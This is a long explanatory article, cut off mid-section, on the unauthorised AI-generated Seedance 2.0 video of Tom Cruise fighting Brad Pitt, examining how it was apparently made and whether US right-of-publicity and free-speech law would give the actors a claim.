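# Use of Tom Cruise's and Brad Pitt's likenesses without consent in the Seedance 2.0 viral video

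## The February 2026 clip and the complaints about likeness

In February 2026, a 15-second video of a fabricated rooftop fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt spread widely on the social network X. Ruairi Robinson, the Irish filmmaker who posted it, said he made it with Seedance 2.0, a program from the Chinese company ByteDance that generates video from a written description, sometimes with pictures or recordings added. Neither actor had agreed to appear. Barmack (2026) noted in *When Pitt Fought Cruise* that no agent had negotiated rights to their likenesses and no actor had signed a contract.

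A likeness is a recognisable image of a person, whether photographed, drawn or generated. A realistic computer-made imitation of a real person's face or voice is often called a digital replica, though the exact definition varies by statute. The clip raises the question of what legal claim a person has when someone makes and publishes such a replica without asking. The answer depends partly on who made the clip, what material they used, and what Cruise and Pitt did about it, and some of these facts are less certain than that week's headlines made them seem.

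### What Robinson posted

The clip looks like a scene from an expensive action film. The New York Times article *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026) described a crumbling rooftop at twilight, sweeping camera angles, stunt choreography, sound effects and haunting music. Other reports described the setting differently. Stenzel's *Viral AI video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt leaves Hollywood flabbergasted* (2026) placed the fight on a Los Angeles overpass, and TechRadar's *'This is unacceptable'* (2026) placed it on the ruins of a city bridge. The two men were immediately recognisable as Cruise and Pitt.

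Robinson also posted other videos with the same faces, and press accounts often conflated them. The most important is a follow-up in which the fighters talk. The imitation Pitt accuses Cruise of killing Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019. The imitation Cruise replies that Epstein "knew too much about our Russia operations" and had to die. Stenzel found both voices strikingly close to the real ones. Proto Thema's *Artificial intelligence and how far it can go* (2026) reproduces a post by Robinson, dated 11 February, with the caption "Jeffrey Epstein knew too much". The New York Times also mentioned a video of Cruise and Pitt battling a robot and one of Pitt fighting a "zombie ninja" with a sword.

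*The (fake) video that makes Hollywood tremble*, by the Italian journalist Trabucchi, is one of the accounts that describe the original fight, which has no dialogue, and the Epstein exchange as a single video. The difference matters a lot for a legal claim. The first clip imitates the actors' faces and bodies, while the talking version also imitates their voices and has one of them confess to a murder. A complaint about a stolen voice or a damaged reputation would have to rest on the talking version.

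### Dates, views and access to the tool

Stenzel and Kotaku (2026) both report that Robinson posted the clip on Tuesday 10 February. The copy of the post embedded in Kotaku's article is dated 11 February, probably because of a difference in time zones.

Many sources date the launch of Seedance 2.0 to 12 February, two days after the clip appeared. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the major Hollywood studios, says in *Fostering Responsible Innovation*, a page on its AI policy, that the tool first launched that day. In March, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch wrote to ByteDance that users had generated the brawl within 24 hours of a launch on 12 February, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'* (2026). This cannot be right, since the clip was already online. The most likely explanation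 is that ByteDance released the model in two stages. On 9 February, ChatAI reported in *ByteDance Introduces Seedance 2.0 With Longer, Multi-Shot AI Video Generation* (2026) that a limited group of users in China had access through two ByteDance apps, Jimeng and Jianying. ByteDance opened the model more widely on 12 February through its Dreamina platform and its AI assistant Doubao, according to Screen Daily. ByteDance's own announcement, *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), bears that date but begins by saying that the company "recently launched" the model.

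The tool was available only in China even after its wider release, according to *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press story of 16 February. It is unclear how an Irish filmmaker was able to use it.

Sources also differ on the date of the MPA's first public statement, which was Thursday 12 February. The Motion Picture Association (2026) gives that date on its own text, and TheWrap's *MPA Demands Seedance 2.0 Halt 'Infringing Activity' After Viral AI Video* also has Thursday. Ortutay's story has Tuesday, which would be 10 February.

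View counts differ mostly because reporters checked on different days. TheWrap reported over 1.2 million views on X that Thursday, and Stenzel reported more than 1.4 million by the evening of 13 February. On 16 February, Inside Edition's *Uproar Over AI-Generated Brad Pitt And Tom Cruise Fight Scene* (2026) reported more than 5 million. That figure may well include the talking version, which had passed 3 million views by 13 February.

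### Did two lines of text suffice?

Robinson's caption began, "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2" (a prompt is the instruction a user types into a generator). Much of the alarm came from this claim, because if two typed lines can produce a convincing Cruise and Pitt, anyone with access to the tool can do the same in a minute or so, with no skill or source material.

Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in film production and visual effects, did not believe it. He argued on his website around 18 February that the clip was made with a "video to video" process, in which a user supplies existing footage and the generator repaints it. Redmond (2026), in *The Tom Cruise & Brad Pitt AI Fight Video Was a Sham*, quoted his reasoning at length. Peterson said that he had found green-screen footage on Seedance's website of two stuntmen performing the same choreography, which ByteDance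 had used for an anime-style demonstration. He inferred that somebody had combined this footage with pictures of the two actors, generated a clip for each camera angle and joined the results. He also noticed that some of the punches visibly miss, and argued that stunt performers miss on purpose to avoid hurting each other, while a purely generated fight would not need such misses.

The argument about punches is weak, because a generator trained on filmed fights will tend to reproduce the pulled punches of stunt performers. The change of camera angle doesn't require anyone to join separate clips either, since ByteDance advertises that the model can produce 15-second videos with several shots. The matching choreography is much better evidence. Peterson published a side-by-side comparison, which *Hollywood uncooked*, in The A.V. Club, found persuasive, though it could not locate the stunt footage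 on Seedance's site, where many links were broken. Robinson's variations also support Peterson's account. They kept the same setting and core choreography while the dialogue, camera angles and details of the characters changed, according to ARY News, in *Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt* (2026). Separate runs from text alone would normally differ in setting and choreography too. However, Seedance 2.0 can also edit a video it has already made, which would keep both the same.

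There is also some doubt about who generated the clip. No Film School's *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm* attributes it to a Chinese company, says Robinson only shared it, and rejects the idea that someone pasted faces onto stuntmen. Robinson's caption does not specify who typed the prompt, but he identified himself in a later post responding to the backlash, asking whether he should "be killed for typing 2 lines and pressing a button", as The New Daily reported in *Clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting causes massive Hollywood backlash* (2026).

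Robinson and Peterson could both be right about the facts, because a two-line prompt can refer to uploaded files. One of ByteDance's sample prompts, only a few lines long, tells the model to take the character from one attached image, the scene from another and the props from a third. So "a 2 line prompt" may be true even if someone also uploaded photographs of Cruise and Pitt and a reel of stunt footage. It is not established whether Robinson or anyone else supplied such files, or recordings of the actors' voices for the talking version.

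### How a generator produces a known face and voice

ByteDance has not disclosed the design of Seedance 2.0 or its training data, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But video generators generally work in similar ways.

The developer starts with a vast collection of videos and images paired with descriptions. In the most common method, called diffusion, the developer adds random noise to footage until nothing recognisable is left, and trains the model to remove the noise step by step, using the description as a guide. Over many examples, the model learns to link words with visual patterns, such as "rooftop" with certain shapes and textures. It links a film star's name with a face in the same way, because plentiful photographs and film scenes captioned with that name show the face from many angles and in many lighting conditions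 and moods. When a user types the name, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, each time moving closer to an image that fits the words. The resulting image is new and need not match any frame of an existing film, but the face is recognisable.

Using a person's name works only if the training data cover that person well, so a private person's name would produce a stranger. Uploading material removes that limit. The model can keep each new frame consistent with the face in a photograph, and it can do something similar with the pitch, timbre and accent of a recorded voice. Seedance 2.0 accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips along with the text. It generates picture and sound together, which helps match lips to speech. A user can also combine movement from one source with appearance from another, for example by putting an actor's face on a stuntman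 throwing a punch. Peterson thought the clip had been made this way.

Responsibility depends partly on whether Robinson uploaded pictures of Cruise and Pitt or typed only their names. ByteDance stated in its launch announcement that using real human portraits as references requires identity verification or prior legal authorisation. If Robinson uploaded pictures, he supplied the faces himself, apparently against that condition. If he typed only names, the model produced the faces, and the condition did not apply because it concerns uploaded portraits.

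### Who complained, and about what

The first well-known reaction came from Rhett Reese, a screenwriter of the *Deadpool* films, who shared the clip on 11 February with the words "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." Some readers took this for enthusiasm. Reese then explained that he was terrified, that the clip had impressed him because it looked so professional, and that people he loved stood to lose their careers. His worry was about jobs, and an equally convincing fight between two invented actors would have alarmed him just as much.

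In the MPA's complaint on 12 February, its chairman, Charles Rivkin, accused ByteDance of "unauthorized use of U.S. copyrighted works on a massive scale" but did not mention actors. Disney then sent ByteDance a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters.

On Friday 13 February, SAG-AFTRA, the US union of screen actors and other performers, which has about 160,000 members, issued a statement siding with the studios and objecting to the use of performers' likenesses. The union said the infringement included "the unauthorized use of our members' voices and likenesses", which "undercuts the ability of human talent to earn a livelihood", according to the text in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns 'Unacceptable' Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*. It also accused ByteDance of disregarding law, ethics, industry standards and basic principles of consent. The statement was a protest rather than a legal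 claim, and it cited no statute and named no actor. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition to which SAG-AFTRA belongs, objected the same day, calling unauthorised replicas of actors a violation of personal autonomy. On 15 February, ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told The New York Times that no studio or streaming service bound by the union's contracts could have made such a fight scene "without the specific, informed consent of those individuals". He acknowledged that such videos may not be malicious, but said they can still violate a person's right to control the use of their image and voice.

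Sean Astin, the union's president, who played Sam in the *Lord of the Rings* films, was also the subject of a Seedance clip. Screen Daily reported that it spoofed the trilogy with imitations of him and his co-star Elijah Wood. Astin had led the union since September 2025, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sean Astin* (2026), a biography filed for a hearing on 30 June 2026. At that hearing he told a House subcommittee that actors make their living by granting employers the use of their faces and voices, but that "in the wild, we do not own them". That remark is too gloomy as a description of existing law, since many US states give people some control over commercial uses of their identity. In *Testimony of Sean Astin* he asked Congress to make voice and likeness the property of every American. He did not mention Seedance or the Cruise and Pitt fight clip.

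Stenzel contacted representatives of both Cruise and Pitt, and The New Daily noted on 16 February that neither actor had commented publicly. No later statement, lawsuit or other legal filing over the clip by either actor or his representatives had come to light by December 2026.

### Works and persons

People in the February 2026 dispute constantly confused copyright with likeness rights. Copyright protects works such as films, scripts, photographs and sound recordings. It belongs to whoever created the work or acquired the rights, which for a Hollywood film is normally a studio. Likeness rights protect a person's face or voice as something that identifies them, whether or not any work has been copied.

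A single video can raise complaints about both copyright and likeness. In the spoof with Astin, the use of the film series' characters is a matter for the films' owners, and the use of the actors' faces is a matter for Astin and Wood. The rooftop fight shows Cruise and Pitt, recognisable as themselves, in a scene that belongs to no known film. Blackburn and Welch still put it first in a list of examples of copyright infringement, next to a rewritten ending of the series *Stranger Things*. There may be a copyright complaint about the films ByteDance used to train its model, but that complaint would belong to the films' owners.

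The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *GenAI Creates Realistic Audiovisual Content* (2026), discussed the clip alongside an Indian case that shows more clearly how rights in a likeness are separate from copyright. Codible Ventures cloned the singer Arijit Singh's voice without his permission and used his likeness in advertising, and Singh went to the Bombay High Court. He could object to the imitation of his voice even if the company had copied none of his songs. Cruise and Pitt could likewise object to the imitation of their faces, whoever owns their films.

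## The right of publicity: what identity covers and which uses are wrongful

In the United States, the natural claim for Cruise or Pitt is the right of publicity, a state-law right to control certain uses of one's identity, mainly commercial ones. Identity means everything that makes a person recognisable, including face, voice, name and manner. According to *From Merchandise to Movies* (Sheffner, 2026), virtually every state lets people sue when a company puts their face on a billboard or a coffee mug without permission, though some states call this a right of privacy. Congress has not enacted a federal version.

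Several of the leading cases apply California law, and many performers live there. The state's courts developed a right of publicity through their own decisions, known as common law, and its legislature created a separate right by statute. In 1983 a California appeal court set out the common-law claim in a case about Clint Eastwood's name and photographs. Adapted to the clip, Cruise would have to prove four premises:

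1. The defendant used his identity.
2. The defendant took his name or likeness to its own advantage, "commercially or otherwise".
3. He did not consent.
4. He suffered an injury as a result.

Pitt would have to prove the same elements as Cruise. Identity and lack of consent look easy for both men to prove. Advantage to the defendant is harder, because Robinson posted the clip for free and most state laws are aimed at people who use someone's likeness to sell something.

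### Baseball cards and two theories of the right

The right of publicity got its name in a dispute between two chewing gum companies. Haelan Laboratories had contracts with baseball players that gave it the exclusive use of their photographs to sell its gum. Its rival Topps knew of these contracts but used photographs of the same players. Topps argued that Haelan had no right to enforce. It said New York law gave a player only a right of privacy, meaning a personal right not to have his feelings hurt by publication, and that he could not transfer this right to a company.

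Writing for the majority of a federal appeals court in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.*, Judge Frank (1953) rejected the argument. He held that a person also has a right in the publicity value of his photograph and can grant one company the exclusive use of it. He observed that many actors and ballplayers don't mind seeing their faces in advertisements and would "feel sorely deprived" if the money stopped. The money depends on exclusivity, since an advertiser has little reason to pay for a face that its competitors can use for free. Frank suggested the name "right of publicity" and thought it didn't matter whether the right was called property.

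Later writers have thought it matters whether the right of publicity is a property right. Mundy-Jackson, in *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*, sets out the arguments for treating it as one, including that stars have earned their public image through years of work and that strangers should not profit from that work without contributing to it. Others compare the right to copyright, which gives people a reason to invest, or to trademarks, which protect buyers from false endorsements. The main alternative comes from William Prosser, a tort scholar, who in 1960 classed the taking of a name or likeness as an invasion of privacy.

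Whether the right is treated as property or privacy affects who can hold it and what a victim can recover. Property can be sold, and damages for its loss follow its market price, so Cruise might recover a large sum and an unknown person almost nothing. A privacy right generally stays with the person, and damages compensate for distress, which an unknown person can feel as strongly as a star. Under the property theory, Robinson wronged Cruise and Pitt by taking a performance they normally sell. Under the privacy theory, the wrong was making them appear to do something they had not chosen to do, whether or not anyone made money from it.

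### A robot, a backing singer and a near-perfect Tom Waits

Three advertising cases from the federal appeals court that covers California show how far identity extends beyond a person's actual face and voice.

Samsung advertised video recorders in magazines with a picture of a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside the letter board of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. The caption read "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Vanna White, the show's hostess, had not consented and was not paid. In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, Judge Goodwin (1992) agreed with the trial court that a robot with mechanical features was not her "likeness" under the California statute, and contrasted it with a mannequin moulded to her precise features. But he held that the common-law right of publicity protects identity however someone evokes it. Earlier courts had allowed claims over a racing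 driver's distinctive car and over a portable toilet sold as "Here's Johnny", the phrase that introduced the television host Johnny Carson. Goodwin wrote that a rule listing nine forbidden methods would only challenge "the clever advertising strategist to come up with the tenth". Judge Alarcon dissented on this point because every California case he had found required a name or a likeness. A jury later awarded White $403,000, according to the University of Oregon's teaching page *Right to Publicity*.

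Cruise and Pitt would not need the broad rule in *White*. A generated face with an actor's exact features is much closer to the moulded mannequin than to the robot, so it should count as a likeness under the statute as well as at common law. It also should not matter if the bodies belonged to stuntmen, as Peterson believed. In 1973, a federal court in New York held that Cary Grant had a protectable right after *Esquire* magazine placed his head on a clothing model's torso. *White* would matter more for less direct imitations, such as when a user avoids an actor's name and face but recreates his costume, stance and most famous stunt.

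The voice cases began when the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial for Ford. Her manager refused, so the agency hired Ula Hedwig, who had been Midler's backing singer for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Although the agency had a licence for the song, Judge Noonan (1988) let Midler's claim go to trial in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, reasoning that a voice is "as distinctive and personal as a face". His holding was limited to the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's widely known, distinctive voice to sell a product. The statute did not help Midler, because it covers a person's own voice and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. Midler eventually won $400,000.

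Tom Waits, who publicly refused to do commercials, sued over a radio ad for Doritos. The agency had hired Stephen Carter, a Waits fan, to sing it, after the musical director warned him that his imitation was so close he might not get the job. Judge Boochever (1992), in *Tom Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*, upheld the verdict for Waits and approved a jury instruction that allowed copying a singer's style. An imitation was unlawful only if it was so good that listeners who knew Waits's voice believed he was singing, not if it merely reminded them of him.

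These rules matter only for the talking version of the fight, since the original has no dialogue. Stenzel thought its voices were strikingly close to the real ones, which is some evidence, but doesn't show that people who knew the real voices were fooled. Robinson's followers also had reason to think they were hearing a machine. No advertiser in *Waits* had disclosed the imitation, so the decision does not settle whether disclosure would defeat a claim. *Midler* and *Waits* also concerned singers, so covering an actor's speaking voice would extend them, but only slightly, because Noonan's own example was a friend recognised by a few words on the phone.

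A cloned voice also makes the statute harder to apply. Noonan found that the statute did not cover Midler's claim because the voice in the recording was another woman's. In a cloned recording no other person speaks, and the program may have generated the sound from recordings of the actor himself. The result could be considered his voice or an imitation of it, and none of these cases decides which. The common-law claim avoids this problem because it covers both.

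Rosenfeld and Chamusco (2026) argue in *As Digital Replicas Improve, Legal Issues Grow* that the right of publicity traditionally assumes a fairly discrete act of appropriation, whereas a generative model synthesises traits of identity. This is a good point about the model, which may contain no picture of Cruise that anyone could find and remove. It is less persuasive about the clip, because publishing a video in which viewers instantly recognised Cruise and Pitt was a discrete act by Robinson.

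### What section 3344 requires

California's *Civil Code section 3344*, in the version in force since 1 January 2026 and therefore when the clip appeared, covers a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness. It applies to anyone who "knowingly" uses one of these without prior consent, either on or in products, merchandise or goods, or to advertise, sell or solicit purchases of goods or services. The knowledge requirement is not among the four common-law premises. The statute also omits the words "or otherwise", which might have covered an advantage unrelated to sales.

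Robinson plainly acted knowingly, since the clip's appeal was that the fighters looked like Cruise and Pitt. There is no sign that either actor consented. Actors can consent in advance by contract, which is why California's AB 2602 regulates contract clauses on digital replicas, but Barmack found no contract or negotiation behind this clip. ByteDance's rule on uploaded portraits could not substitute for the actors' permission.

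The statute exempts news, public affairs and sports broadcasts as well as political campaigns, so a programme such as *Inside Edition* could show the clip in a report about it. Advertising near a video does not by itself create liability. If X had placed paid advertisements beside Robinson's post, a court would have to decide, as a question of fact, whether the use of the actors' faces was directly connected with the advertisements.

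A successful claimant recovers the greater of his actual damages or $750 in statutory damages, a sum set by law that he can recover without proving the amount of his loss. He also recovers any profits the defendant made from the use that his actual damages do not already include. To establish those profits, he has to prove only the gross revenue, and the defendant has to prove the expenses to deduct from it. The court can add punitive damages. The winner recovers legal fees from the loser, so an actor who sued Robinson and lost could have to pay Robinson's lawyers.

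Since January 2026, the statute has also provided for court orders to take material down, normally within two business days of service. That is slow for a clip that drew over a million views in its first two days, but an order could still limit later copies.

The word "likeness" in California's statute already covers the faces in the clip, so they don't need a special clause on digital replicas. The codified text contains no such clause, although Hunton's *California Adds Injunctive Relief to its Right of Publicity Statute* (2025) reports that SB 683, the bill that added injunctive relief, also extended the statute to digital replicas. The discrepancy may come from a companion bill, SB 11, whose additional changes SB 683 would have incorporated only if both bills became law, according to CalMatters.

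Neither actor has publicly described an injury. The most obvious one would be a lost fee. Noonan valued Midler's voice at what the market would have paid her to sing the commercial, and one could price a 15-second fight between Cruise and Pitt the same way. But nobody was going to hire them for Robinson's clip, so it is hard to identify a sale they lost. Boochever confirmed that distress and damage to reputation also count as injuries at common law. Those would be more plausible for the version in which an imitation Cruise admits to murder.

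### New York and the newer replica laws

Section 50 of New York's Civil Rights Law makes it a crime to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 51 lets the person sue over the same uses, and since 1995 it has also covered voice, according to the online guide Right of Publicity Roadmap. Sheffner cites a 2018 decision that a digital avatar can be a "portrait", in a case the actress Lindsay Lohan brought against a video-game company. Like section 3344, the New York provisions require a claimant to connect the use with advertising or trade, which is the point that matters most for the clip.

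Several states have expanded the right of publicity since 2020, mostly because of digital replicas, and some of the broadest new rights belong to the dead. In December 2025 New York changed its law on deceased performers so that using a replica in a film, a sound recording or a live musical performance generally requires the heirs' consent, even if the use isn't advertising. Bigman, in *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment*, notes that the change includes fairly generous exceptions, including parody and depictions of a performer as himself. New York's new definition of a replica covers a computer-generated, highly realistic performance in which viewers can readily identify the person. It also covers a real performance whose "fundamental character" someone has materially altered, as Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note* shows. California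 made a similar change for the dead in 2024. In both states, a studio now needs permission to put a dead star's replica in many films, even though a living star's claim still depends on a link with commerce.

Illinois gives living people broader protection. *Public Act 103-0836*, in effect since January 2025, keeps the rule against using a person's identity for commercial purposes without written consent. It also bans distributing a recording or video to the public, even for noncommercial purposes, when the distributor actually knows that it contains a digital replica made without the person's consent. The act defines a replica as a newly created electronic representation of a real person, made with a computer or similar technology, in a work where that person did not actually perform. A reasonable person must believe that it imitates that particular individual, but need not believe that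 the footage is real.

On its face, the Illinois ban covers Robinson's post, and even people who shared the clip knowing that neither actor had agreed. But it has exceptions for comment, satire and parody, so Reese, who shared the clip with a gloomy remark about his profession, would probably be exempt. Another exception allows a fictionalised depiction of a person as himself, unless it gives a reasonable viewer the false impression that the recording is authentic or that the person took part. Robinson said in his caption that the clip came from Seedance, so people who read the caption are less likely to get that impression. Someone who reposted the video without the caption would have a weaker claim to this exception.

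Washington State's definition has depended on deception from the start. A "forged digital likeness", as quoted in Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026), must be indistinguishable from a genuine recording, misrepresent the person's appearance, speech or conduct, and be likely to deceive a reasonable person into thinking it genuine. Lawyers disagree about which uses the law covers. IP & Media Law Updates' *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law* reads it as reaching non-commercial and expressive uses, while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT, 2026) describes it as covering "certain commercial contexts". The Washington State Legislature's *SB 5886*, as first introduced, supports the narrower reading because it ties the new term to goods sold in the state and to advertising. A law can cover a non-commercial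 use such as a charity's fundraising without covering a free film. The law took effect only in June 2026, so it could not cover the original post in February.

Louisiana's rule for living performers in scripted works requires a clear impression that the performer is actually playing a fictional character, but the two men in the clip seem to be playing themselves. Montana's law on unauthorised digital replication came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 also covers uses beyond advertising.

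| Law | Whom it protects | Must the use involve selling or advertising? |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 3344 | The living | Yes |
| New York, sections 50–51 | The living | Yes, or another purpose of trade |
| New York, 2025 replica rule | Deceased performers | No |
| California, 2024 replica rule | Deceased personalities | No |
| Illinois, replica rule | The living and the dead | No, but the distributor must know |
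| Washington, 2026 amendment | The living and certain dead | Probably, though lawyers disagree |

### Three uses of the same clip

The three cases below show how much the commercial requirement matters by changing who uses the same 15-second video. The first is what Robinson did, and the other two are hypothetical.

**A free post by a filmmaker.** Robinson charged nothing for the clip and, as far as anyone has reported, sold nothing with it. A lawyer for the actors could argue that the clip advertised Robinson himself, since a director gains from an audience of over a million, but that reasoning would make every short film an advertisement for its director. Sheffner is also right that American courts protect films as expression even when their makers earn money from them. The common-law phrase "commercially or otherwise" helps the actors more, because professional attention is an advantage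 of some kind. But Noonan stressed in *Midler* that the purpose of a use is central and that an "informative or cultural" purpose brings immunity. A court would also have to consider California's transformative-use test, which protects works that add enough new expression to a celebrity's likeness. The actors' claim is weak under section 3344 and New York law, somewhat stronger at common law and strongest under the Illinois replica rule.

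This assessment could change if ByteDance gave Robinson access to Seedance in return for the post, which would then start to look like paid promotion. In his caption, Robinson named the tool and boasted of how little effort it took, as an advertisement would. It is still unclear how he got access to a program available only in China, but nothing published so far indicates such an arrangement.

If ByteDance had put the fight on its launch page to show what Seedance can do, it would be using both likenesses to advertise a service, which section 3344 and section 51 both cover. The clip's entertainment value would not help ByteDance, nor would the fact that it truthfully showed the product's output. Samsung's advertisement was also a joke, and Goodwin found the joke subservient to the message "buy Samsung VCRs". ByteDance's best defence would probably be that it did not knowingly use the likenesses.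 That defence would be weak if an employee picked the clip, because the employee would know whose faces were in it. If software automatically filled a gallery with popular videos, knowledge would be much harder to prove, at least until somebody complained.

Suppose a soft-drink company buys the clip from Robinson and turns it into an advertisement by adding its logo at the end. This would be much like *Midler*, but with faces instead of a voice. All four premises hold, and the lost fee is easy to identify because companies hire film stars to sell drinks. Robinson's permission would be no defence. He could license whatever rights he had in the video, just as the owner of Midler's song licensed the song, but he could not license Cruise's face. Illinois's commercial rule would also apply, because its exemption for films does not cover commercial advertisements.

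The wrongfulness of using the same replica therefore varies greatly. This makes sense on the property theory, since only the advertiser and perhaps ByteDance have taken something they would normally have to buy. But it is much harder to defend on the privacy theory, because a realistic false scene may upset the person in it regardless of who profits.

### A worked example of damages

Take the soft-drink advertisement and assume, purely for illustration, that Pitt would have charged $2 million to appear in it. The company earned $10 million in gross revenue attributable to the use of his face, and can prove $7 million in expenses. Under section 3344 the award before punitive damages and legal fees is:

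award = the greater of $750 and actual damages + (revenue − expenses − any profit already counted in actual damages)

Pitt's actual damages are the $2 million fee, and the company's profit is $3 million. Of that profit, $2 million exists only because the company did not pay him, so a court that wanted to avoid counting the fee twice would add only the remaining $1 million, for a total of $3 million. If the company had kept no records and could prove no expenses, the same calculation would give $2 million plus $8 million, or $10 million. Cruise would have a separate claim for his own fee, and a court would have to divide the profits between the two men.

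Under the same formula, with no revenue and no provable loss, each man would recover only $750 for Robinson's free post. A court would first have to accept that the post fell within the statute. Proof of distress would raise the actual damages, but neither man has said that he suffered any.

Common-law damages can include more than a lost fee. The jury gave Waits $100,000 for the market value of his services, $200,000 for injury to his feelings and $75,000 for damage to his goodwill and future publicity value. It added $2 million in punitive damages, largely because the agency knew of the *Midler* decision, had recorded a safer version with another singer and still recommended Carter's. A company that used the Cruise and Pitt clip in an advertisement after the uproar of February 2026 would find it hard to claim ignorance.

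### Should the right extend to free clips?

Some legislatures have begun to drop the commercial requirement, and the actors' claim against Robinson would be far stronger if more of them did. Sheffner, a senior lawyer at the MPA who wrote the article in his own name, opposes much of this trend. His position shows that the studios' interests differ from the actors'. The MPA complained about Seedance, but its members also make films about real people and do not want to need permission from everyone they portray. Sheffner argues that the right of publicity has no place in films, songs and news, and that even a meritless claim can deter speech because the defendant must pay to fight it. The makers of one docudrama about a convicted murderer spent eight years in litigation before they won.

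Sheffner also explains that pressure for new laws arose because existing ones often failed to cover videos that weren't used to sell anything, such as the "deepfake Tom Cruise" already popular on TikTok in 2021. Bigman thinks the exceptions in the new statutes are probably enough to make them constitutional on their face, but expects difficult cases about parody, fictionalised docudrama and art. New York's narrow definition of a replica also meets part of Sheffner's concern. It covers only computer-generated performances, so an actress who plays a dead star in make-up falls outside it.

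Madow (1993) raised an older objection in *Private Ownership of Public Image*, complaining that the right's supporters showed "surprisingly little interest in the basic question of justification". Some of the usual justifications seem weak when applied to the clip. Cruise and Pitt built their careers without a special right over digital replicas, so it is hard to believe that actors need one as an incentive to become famous. Concern about false endorsement is irrelevant because the video contains no endorsement.

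The argument from labour is stronger. Madow distinguished three sources of a celebrity's value: public interest in the person's life, merchandise, and advertising. Mundy-Jackson observes that a leading actor's performance in a film doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The clip imitates such a performance. If producers can generate a convincing fight, actors may lose acting work, which is more serious than losing a merchandise fee. But this is more a reason to worry about studios and advertisers than about a single free post, which replaced no job that anyone has identified.

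Mundy-Jackson warns that actors could sign away a stronger property right. Contestants on *America's Got Talent* already give up their publicity rights in perpetuity, including for media not yet invented. A young actor with little bargaining power could do the same with his replica, and someone else could then use it lawfully. Mundy-Jackson argues that courts should be reluctant to enforce such contracts unless legislatures approve them. This would preserve part of the privacy theory, since it treats a person's face as something he can license but never entirely sell.

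## When free speech protects an unauthorised likeness

Even if Cruise and Pitt could prove every element of a right of publicity claim, Robinson could answer that the clip is speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what states can forbid people to say, including about celebrities. Mundy-Jackson gives the example of Nike, which has a lifetime deal with the basketball player LeBron James but can't stop the sports channel ESPN from running stories about him.

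### Films about real people

In June 2017 the actress Olivia de Havilland, aged 100, sued the makers of *Feud: Bette and Joan*, a television drama about the rivalry between Bette Davis and Joan Crawford. Catherine Zeta-Jones played de Havilland for less than 17 of the series' 392 minutes. The writers had not asked de Havilland's permission. They invented an interview with her and had her character call her sister a "bitch", though the real de Havilland had said "dragon lady". Her expert valued the use of her identity at between $1.38 million and $2.1 million.

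In *De Havilland v. FX Networks, LLC* (2018), the California Court of Appeal reversed a trial judge who had let the case go ahead because the producers had tried to make the portrayal as realistic as possible. The court objected that, under this reasoning, the more accurately a film portrayed someone, the more easily that person could sue. It held that people portrayed in films have no right to approve or veto the portrayal, and that creators keep their free-speech protection when they charge for their work. HBO, for example, could portray the politician Sarah Palin in *Game Change* without buying her rights. Producers often pay the people they portray, either for their recollections or to avoid a lawsuit, but the court held that the Constitution does not require them to.

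The portrayal does not have to be true either. The court relied on a 1979 case about a fictionalised television film of the life of silent-film star Rudolph Valentino. Valentino's nephew complained that the makers knew their story was false. California's chief justice answered that fiction and fact have equal constitutional standing, and three other justices agreed, giving her view a majority on the state's Supreme Court.

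The MPA, under an earlier name, and Netflix supported the producers in de Havilland's case, while SAG-AFTRA supported de Havilland. The two sides disagreed about such films long before both condemned Seedance.

### The human cannonball

The US Supreme Court has reviewed a state's right of publicity only once, in a case brought by Hugo Zacchini, who performed a 15-second act of being shot from a cannon into a net some 200 feet away. At an Ohio county fair in 1972, he asked a freelance reporter not to film him. The reporter returned the next day on a television producer's instructions and filmed the entire act. The station showed it on the evening news with friendly commentary, and Zacchini sued for $25,000.

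In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment did not entitle a television station to broadcast Zacchini's whole act without paying him. The station could have reported on Zacchini, and a report with his picture would have been a very different case. But broadcasting the whole act threatened his living, because people who had seen it for free on television would be less willing to pay to see it. Justice White thought Zacchini's claim might be the strongest kind of publicity claim, because the station had taken "the very activity by which the entertainer acquired his reputation".

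That phrase suits Cruise and Pitt, who are famous partly for scenes like the one in the clip. But the station showed a real performance by Zacchini, and neither actor performed the rooftop fight. White also noted that Zacchini was not trying to stop the station from staging its own cannonball act. If Peterson is right that someone repainted footage of two stuntmen, the clip took the stuntmen's complete performance, and they may have agreed to it.

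Justice Powell, dissenting, doubted that "entire act" was a workable standard even for a human cannonball, since the fanfare before the explosion might be part of the act. The standard is harder still to apply to a film star, because no particular 15 seconds amounts to Tom Cruise's entire act.

### The Three Stooges and two half-worm villains

*Zacchini* did not settle when free speech protects someone who copies a person's appearance but not a whole performance. California courts mainly decide this with the transformative-use test, which comes from a case about T-shirts.

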